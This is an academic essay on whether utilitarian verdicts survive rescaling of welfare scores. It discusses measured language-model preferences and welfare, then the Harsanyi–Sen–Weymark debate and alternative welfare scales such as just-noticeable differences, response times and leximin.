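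The share of experiences scored above zero stays the same under any increasing rescaling that keeps zero fixed, but the average can change sign. If we treat Gemini's 18 published scores as 18 single experiences, they add up to −0.09, so their average is just below zero. Cubing the scores preserves their order and keeps zero fixed, but it raises the total to 5.08 and makes the average positive, because the score of 2.30 becomes 12.17. Eight of the 18 scores are positive either way. The shares remain comparable across language models even if we rescale each model's scores with a different increasing function, as long as every function keeps zero fixed.

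The Index gains this robustness by ignoring how bad each negative interaction is, which matters to a utilitarian. It counts each acceptable interaction as 1 and each confidently negative one as 0, much as a very steep sigmoid centered at zero would. A language model with a few terrible experiences can therefore rank above one with slightly more experiences that are only mildly bad.

The share also depends on getting the zero point right. If we lowered Gemini's zero point by 0.35, or 9 percent of the range of its scores, 12 of the 18 kinds of interaction would be positive instead of 8. A total is sensitive to the same error whenever the number of conversations varies, as in our earlier choice between groups of two and three people.

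The word "confidently" also makes the Index depend on how much a model's utilities vary. Suppose two language models both give an experience an average utility of −0.5, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1. The probability that a draw falls below zero is 99 percent for the first and 69 percent for the second. If the Index requires 90 percent confidence, it counts the experience as negative only for the first. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models choose more decisively, so some of their apparent unhappiness could come from their consistency. A rule based on probabilities like these would at least give the same result after the draws were rescaled, whereas a rule that counted every score below −0.5 would do so only if the tester rescaled the cutoff as well.

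### The same outcomes in other formats

Within one format, the utilities are quite stable. When Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, relabeled the options or placed the questions after long programming tasks, GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated. Ren and colleagues found that their measures of wellbeing agreed more closely in larger models. They also optimized images using only forced choices, and the images raised average self-reports from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7.

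Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, reports much less stability across formats. The study put the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, to eight language models in five formats:

- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of the model's own forced choice
- an offer of points at a cost that increases in numbered steps
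- the same offer, with the cost described in words
- a direct request for an exchange rate.

About 87.6 percent of the variance that distinguished one language model's preferences from another's depended on the format. In simulated data with no real format effect, the same calculation gave an average of 27.8 percent. Hung estimates that a new set of five formats would reproduce only about 35 percent of the variance in a model's preferences over the 15 outcomes. Raising this to 80 percent would take about 38 formats, by the same estimate. Asking each question more often helped much less than adding formats.

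Differences in scale could explain some of this. Hung standardized the scores from each format, which removes differences in zero and unit but not uneven stretching. Uneven stretching cannot easily explain the correlations, though. Across outcomes, forced choices had a correlation of 0.99 with predicted choices but only 0.01 with the numbered costs and −0.29 with the costs described in words. If two formats ranked one model's outcomes in the same order, their scores would correlate positively however unevenly we stretched either scale. These figures are averages over eight models, so other explanations are possible, but they suggest that the order itself changed. If it did, the utilities lack the stable order that the rescaling test requires.

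The main calculation covers only five of the eight language models because the other three gave too many unusable answers. Hung also had to write part of the format that described costs in words, and if that part ran in the wrong direction, it could have produced the negative correlation. Some preferences, especially those about human oversight, persisted when the format changed. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation, Hung found no stable difference between models.

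Exchange rates may be similarly fragile. Hung reports that when Trhlik and colleagues changed the language models' deployment context, exchange rates moved by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1. Asking models for their rates directly does little to check them, because Claude gave a rate of exactly zero on every item that Hung could score, and Gemini did so on 96 percent.

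### Choices, effort and welfare

A stable utility might still have little influence on what a language model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven language models, and the utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

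Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, with a confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so the incentive made no clear difference. Telling the language models to try hard gave a win rate of 76.8 percent against the ordinary prompt, so they could have done better. They did respond when told that winning would fund something harmful, and their work then won only 40.5 percent of the time against work done with no such promise.

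Rescaling cannot account for this gap, because the top third of a ranking remains the top third under every increasing function. However, the experiment measured effort, and preferences may influence other behavior. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, a language model had to learn by trial and error which of four options led to images it strongly preferred. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B picked that option 82 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that repeated rejection lowers a model's sense of how it is doing, and that this state predicts actions relevant to safety.

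Even if the utilities do guide behavior, they may not measure welfare. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that agreement between welfare measures may come from shared training instead of a hidden state that all the measures detect. Developers shape both a language model and the signs of its welfare, so Xiao and colleagues conclude that ordinary development decisions can create or suppress the evidence. Their argument leaves open whether a trained state could be good or bad for a model, but it makes agreement between the measures weaker evidence than it would be in animals, whose behavior nobody designed. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested a possible link between reported feelings and choices by asking language models how they would feel about sums of money. It found no robust evidence that the answers helped explain the models' choices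 after accounting for the utility of the money.

Many of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* do not concern the language model. A model may prefer less poverty, but a fall in poverty makes the model better off only if welfare consists in getting what one prefers. Experienced utility comes closer to welfare, but some models ranked images that look like colored noise to people above the statement "cancer is cured." A utilitarian would also count the welfare of cancer patients, and we cannot tell from the model's choices alone how its gains compare with theirs.

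## Harsanyi, Sen and Weymark: is one welfare scale the correct one?

So far, we have treated every order-preserving rescaling as a fair alternative to a model's own scores. Someone who believes that one scale of welfare is correct will object that a flip in the verdict under any other scale shows nothing. Suppose one route has legs of 1 and 9 kilometers, and another has legs of 4 and 5. The first route is 10 kilometers long and the second is 9. If we add the logarithms of the legs instead, the second route has the higher total, but nobody would conclude that the length of a route is arbitrary, because length is the sum of the legs themselves.

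We trust kilometers because we can lay measuring rods end to end, but we have no similar way to compare Ann's loss with Ben's gain. Anyone who makes this objection therefore has to say what fixes the scale of welfare. The best-known answer relies on choices under risk.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The answer comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Its central theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

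1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The first premise implies that each person i has a utility function u_i whose average, weighted by the probabilities, ranks lotteries correctly for that person. This is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and only its unit and zero point are arbitrary. The second premise gives a similar function V for the overall ranking. The theorem states that

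V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_n u_n + b,

where every weight a_i is positive.

The third premise makes V depend only on the list of individual utilities. If a lottery gives an even chance of two others, each person's utility is halfway between their utilities in those two, and V is halfway between its two values. The same holds for any other odds, with the averages weighted to match. V therefore turns every weighted average of two lists into the same weighted average of their values, and only a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant does that.

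Harsanyi's theorem does not imply that people's utilities get equal weight, because each person's utility has an arbitrary unit. Greaves accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. The longer dispute is about whether these utilities measure welfare at all.

### Sen and Weymark's objection

Amartya Sen replied that Harsanyi had shown only that the overall ranking is linear in a particular kind of number. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, made the objection formal. Let w_i be person i's welfare, and suppose that u_i = f(w_i), where f is strictly increasing but not a straight line. With equal weights, the theorem then ranks actions by

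f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_n),

which is the sum of rescaled welfare and can disagree with the sum of welfare.

Suppose Ann's and Ben's true welfare levels are 1 and 9 under action A, and 4 and 5 under action B. Suppose also that each of them is indifferent between a guaranteed welfare of 4 and an even chance of 1 or 9. The square root of welfare fits this indifference, because the average of √1 and √9 is 2, which is √4. If their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are the square roots of their welfare, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is higher under B (4.24 to 4), while total welfare is higher under A (10 to 9).

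Weymark added that the axioms concern only the order of lotteries, so they don't require us to represent that order with an expected utility. We could square each person's expected utility and still rank that person's lotteries correctly. We would then get the same overall ranking by adding the square roots of the new numbers, rather than the numbers themselves.

### Do attitudes to risk show how much outcomes matter?

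Harsanyi's defenders can answer that choices among gambles show the size of welfare differences. If Ann swaps a guaranteed welfare of 4 for the coin toss, she goes up to 9 on heads and down to 1 on tails. The two results are equally likely, so her indifference to the swap suggests that the rise and the fall matter equally to her. On this view, her welfare levels should be numbered 1, 2 and 3 rather than 1, 4 and 9, and the sum that favors B is correct.

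Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, consider this connection between gambles and welfare differences but object that it assumes what Sen disputes. Ann might simply dislike risk. They instead defend Harsanyi by asking what happens if a utilitarian keeps an independent measure of welfare and also accepts Harsanyi's premises.

Ann and Ben are each indifferent between both having a welfare of 4 for certain and a coin toss that gives one of them 1 and the other 9. By the third premise, the two options are therefore equally good. But total welfare is 10 however the coin lands, compared with 8 for the certain outcome. A utilitarian who follows expected utility theory must therefore prefer the toss, so the premises contradict the welfare numbers.

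Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that this happens whenever the utilities are not straight-line functions of welfare, provided people's welfare can vary independently enough. With two people, the utilitarian's own utility is some function F of total welfare, and Harsanyi's theorem makes it a sum of individual terms:

F(w₁ + w₂) = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂).

If Ann's welfare rises by h, the right side rises by an amount that does not depend on Ben's welfare. The left side must rise by the same amount, so adding h to the total raises F equally wherever the total starts. F is therefore a straight line, and f₁ and f₂ must be straight lines with the same slope.

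The argument is a problem for a utilitarian who thinks welfare and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility differ, but such a utilitarian can answer it by rejecting a premise. An egalitarian may think the coin toss is worse than giving both people 4, because it is certain to leave one of them far behind. This means rejecting the third premise, under which only each person's prospects before the toss matter. Weymark was also not persuaded by defenses by John Broome and Mathias Risse. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he concedes that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept that it settles the dispute.

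Greaves proposes that the question may have had no answer. Before decision theory, "well-being" may have had a clear enough meaning to say which life was better but not by how much. Greaves compares this with asking whether one cubic package is "twice as big" as another, which could mean width, face area or volume. We can extend the example to sums. Two cubes with sides of 2 and 5 have less total width than two cubes with sides of 4 (7 against 8) but more total volume (133 against 128). If welfare is like size, Harsanyi was free to define "well-being" precisely in terms of gambles, and a verdict that flips under rescaling depends on which precise meaning we choose.

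Even if we accept Harsanyi's answer, it does not determine the welfare scale of a model like the one trained on ETHICS, because the dataset's labelers did not choose among gambles.

### Other ways to fix the scale

Economists and computer scientists have proposed welfare scales based on other evidence. Each scale narrows the range of rescalings a tester should consider, but depends on an assumption that the evidence cannot establish.

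| Evidence | Assumption | Rescalings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Which differences a person notices | Every noticeable step counts equally | Any that keep the number of steps between outcomes |
| The order of a person's response times | Faster choices mean larger gaps | Any that keep the gaps in the same order |
| Preferences among bundles of goods | Several axioms of fairness | A common concave function, plus other ways of comparing people |
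| Preferences, and a transfer that benefits everyone | Each unit of the transfer adds the same utility for everyone | One multiplier for everyone and a constant for each person |

**Noticeable differences.** Most people can't taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee, but they can taste a spoonful. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change a person detects with a chosen probability, usually 75 percent. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) develops the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 proposal to use these differences as units of utility.

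Under their main axiom, society prefers a change that affects only one person's goods if and only if that person prefers it. Society also has its own threshold for differences too small to matter. One noticeable step for Ann must then equal one step for society, whatever Ben has, and the same is true of Ben's steps. If we move from one allocation to another by changing one person's goods at a time, the total change for society is the sum of everyone's steps. The result holds exactly for allocations that are whole numbers of steps apart.

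A rescaling can still stretch or compress parts of a step, but this changes each person's gain or loss by less than one step. It therefore cannot flip a verdict if the winning action's total lead is at least one step per affected person. If each point of welfare is one step, Ann's loss of 3 and Ben's gain of 4 are whole numbers of steps and cannot change. This rules out the logarithm, and action A wins.

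This also gives a possible reason to add Bradley–Terry scores. A gap of ln 3, or about 1.10 points, gives a 75 percent chance of choosing the better outcome. If we treat that gap as one noticeable step and fit the scores separately to each person's repeated choices, the step is the same length for everyone. This reason doesn't apply if the scores come from many people's single choices, because the gaps then partly measure disagreement between people.

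Ng also defends Edgeworth's unit in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, but noticing more differences is not clearly the same as benefiting more. Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a wine expert who notices many steps between a fine wine and an ordinary one, while a novice notices few. The sum is larger if the expert gets the fine wine. They reply that the novice could learn to appreciate it, so sharing may produce a larger sum over many years, but this would not help a novice who can't learn.

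**Response times.** People often choose faster when they have a stronger preference. In 2023 the economists Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer applied this idea to happiness surveys, where a quick answer suggests that someone is far from the cutoff between two answers. *ResponseRank* applies it to reward models. The method sorts one annotator's comparisons by response time, then trains the model to give larger score gaps to faster choices. It does not compare times between annotators, because some people are generally slower.

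In simulations, the method predicted preferences as well as the standard Bradley–Terry method with 61 to 83 percent as much data. A control with shuffled times confirmed that the benefit came from the response times.

A full ranking of gaps can determine far more than a ranking of outcomes. If the gap from x to y equals the gap from y to z, then y is halfway between x and z, and with enough outcomes we can divide the scale into equal steps. Only each person's unit and zero point are then undetermined. But a finite set of response times leaves more of the scale undetermined, and it cannot show how Ann's gaps compare with Ben's. Speed may also reflect how easy a choice is, since people may reject a text with an obvious spelling error as quickly as they reject dangerous advice.

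Piacquadio (2016) begins *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism* with a warning about utilities estimated from choices. Two analysts agree on how two people trade off consumption and leisure, but one measures consumption in dollars and the other in thousands of dollars. With the utility formulas in the example, switching to dollars multiplies the first person's utility by 100 and the second's by 10. The analyst using dollars therefore gives the first person ten times as much weight, relative to the second, as the other analyst does, even though they agree about both people's preferences.

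Piacquadio instead derives a scale from axioms about what society should value. One requires that nobody count as more deserving than anyone else. Another requires that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off person with the same preferences never make things worse. With four further axioms, these imply that society ranks allocations by a sum of well-being indices.

To compare people with different preferences, society chooses a series of ever larger opportunity sets, such as everything a person could buy with a given budget. Two people are equally well off if each is as satisfied as they would be with their favorite option from the same set. Society also chooses a concave function to express its aversion to inequality. The axioms therefore justify adding up welfare but leave much of the scale to ethical judgment.

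**A common unit.** *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, from August 2026, looks for something outside people's minds that can serve as a measuring rod. It considers transfers, written φ_t, that add t units of some real or abstract good to a situation x. A set of utility functions has a common unit if

u_i(φ_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t

for every person i and every feasible transfer. If everyone's utility rises by 1 with each extra dollar, for example, the unit is a dollar. No such unit exists if people's interests are so opposed that no small change benefits them all.

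Choosing a unit fixes the utilitarian verdict, but the same preferences may allow several units. For people who follow expected utility theory, one kind of unit leads to Harsanyi's weighted sum. Another leads to the sum of the logarithms of their expected utilities, measured from the worst outcome, which ranks actions by the product of those utilities. If preferences are varied enough, the only other possibilities are mixtures of the two, including utilities of the form ln(u + k), where k depends on the unit.

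To apply this to our first example, suppose A gives Ann and Ben expected utilities of 1 and 9, the alternative gives them 4 and 5, all measured from the worst outcome, and k is the same for both people. Then A wins if (1 + k)(9 + k) exceeds (4 + k)(5 + k), which happens when k is above 11. The tester no longer has to consider every increasing function, but the verdict still depends on the unit.

The paper also gives an example in which the choice of scale reverses the ranking of two taxes that raise the same revenue from three households. If we add up the households' losses in money at reference prices, the second tax does less harm (1.31 against 1.55). If we take the logarithm of each household's money measure before adding, the first tax does less harm (0.65 against 0.88). The logarithms have a common unit, a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, while the money measures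 have none. This is a reason to prefer the logarithms as a consistent set of numbers, but it is weaker evidence that they measure welfare, since the paper makes no claim about what people feel.

### Partial knowledge of differences

A tester may know how some welfare differences compare without knowing the whole scale. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, Pivato (2011) starts from judgments that one change in a person's situation is a bigger improvement than another. These judgments can leave some pairs of changes unranked. One action then ranks at least as high as another if its total utility is at least as high under every utility function that agrees with the judgments.

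A single judgment about welfare differences can be enough to settle the verdict. In the example with Ann, Ben and Carla, B wins only if the step from 4 to 5 is larger than the steps from 1 to 2 and from 6 to 9 combined. If people judge that going from 6 to 9 is at least as big an improvement as going from 4 to 5, A wins under every rescaling consistent with that judgment.

Pivato's consistency conditions also let a tester combine small judgments into larger ones. In the two-person example, A wins if going from 5 to 9 is a bigger improvement than going from 1 to 4. That judgment follows if 5 to 7 is a bigger improvement than 1 to 2, and 7 to 9 is a bigger improvement than 2 to 4.

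With many scores, the tester can add each judgment to the earlier linear program as an inequality, then search for gaps between scores that satisfy every judgment and put the other action ahead. If no such gaps exist, the verdict survives, provided that the judgments don't contradict each other, meaning that at least one set of gaps satisfies them all. With no judgments, the method is the same as checking rank dominance.

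Pivato proves that, under certain conditions, this ranking contains only the comparisons shared by every ranking that respects unanimous gains and treats people alike. A developer who wants a verdict in the remaining cases has to collect more judgments or make a stronger assumption.

### Concave rescaling as an ethical view

Prioritarianism is the view that benefiting someone matters more the worse off they are. A prioritarian ranks actions by g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_n), where g is increasing and concave. The prioritarian agrees with the utilitarian that choosing A gains Ben 4 points and loses Ann only 3, but if g is the square root, the prioritarian prefers B because Ann has less. Both accept the same welfare scores, so the change in verdict reflects a moral disagreement.

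As we saw with the health officials, policy choices alone may not show whether a concave function reflects an ethical view or the way welfare is measured. Piacquadio makes the same point about income, where a concave curve could reflect diminishing utility or a dislike of inequality. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, treat the degree of concavity as a value judgment on which rational people can disagree completely.

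Cases that affect only one person can separate the readings. Suppose Ann can have a guaranteed welfare of 4.5 or an even chance of 1 or 9, and that a higher expected welfare is better for her. The gamble is then better for Ann, because its expected welfare is 5. A prioritarian who averages the square roots of welfare across outcomes gets 2 for the gamble and 2.12 for the guaranteed option. This prioritarian chooses the option that is worse for Ann, even though nobody else is affected, and so rejects Harsanyi's third premise.

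A prioritarian can avoid this by averaging first and taking the square root afterward, but that conflicts with the second premise. Suppose a coin toss gives Ann a welfare of 1 and Ben 9, or the reverse. Each has an expected welfare of 5, so the toss has a value of 2√5, or 4.47. Giving each 4.5 for certain has a value of 4.24. The toss therefore ranks higher, even though each of its possible results has a value of only 4. If we instead treat the square root as a correction to how welfare is measured, we can keep all three premises.

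The developer's choice of reading matters because the same concern could be counted twice. In the first example, A wins if we raise each score to the power of 0.8. If the labelers had already compressed the scores this way, applying the power again would give an exponent of 0.64, and B would win. The prioritarian reading covers only concave functions, so it gives no reason to worry about a verdict that flips only under a sigmoid.

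### Rules for when nothing fixes the scale

If nothing fixes the scale, we can still look for rankings that don't depend on it. Informational invariance requires a ranking to stay the same under all changes to the welfare scores that lose no meaningful information. The rescaling test checks for one form of this invariance, which belongs to a framework Sen introduced in 1970.

Sen also saw a problem with the requirement. If everyone's numbers double, people may be better off, or the analyst may have halved the unit. Morreau and Weymark give an example in which option x has utilities of 40 and 70, while y has 50 and 50. Society chooses the option with the larger sum unless someone falls below 30, in which case it favors the worst-off person. It therefore chooses x, 110 to 100. If everyone's welfare then halves, the utilities become 20 and 35 against 25 and 25, and society chooses y. If the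 analyst also halves the unit, the original numbers return, but people are no better off, so society should still choose y. A rule that depends only on the numbers would choose x again.

Morreau and Weymark therefore include the scale in the information a rule can use. In their example, the threshold of 30 would become 60 when the unit halves. Similarly, in the rescaling test, a developer who knows that a model's scores are logarithms of welfare can exponentiate them before adding and recover the original utilitarian verdict. A changed verdict is a problem only when nobody knows which scale the scores are on.

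In that case, the developer could use a rule that depends only on the order of the scores, such as ranking by the lowest or median score. Another such rule is leximin, which compares the lowest scores first and breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest, then the third-lowest, and so on. Scores of 1 and 2 tie with scores of 1 and 9 when ranked by the lowest score alone, but leximin ranks the second pair higher.

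Leximin and the lowest-score rule both ignore the size of gains and losses. Suppose one action gives one person a score of 1 and 999 people a score of 9, and another gives everyone 1.1. Both rules rank the second action higher, even though it gives one person only 0.1 points more and the other 999 people 7.9 points less each.

Ranking by the median can favor an action that greatly harms the people at the bottom. If one action gives five people scores of 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and another gives them 0, 0, 6, 6 and 6, the second has the higher median, even though three people gain only 1 point each and the other two lose 4 points each.
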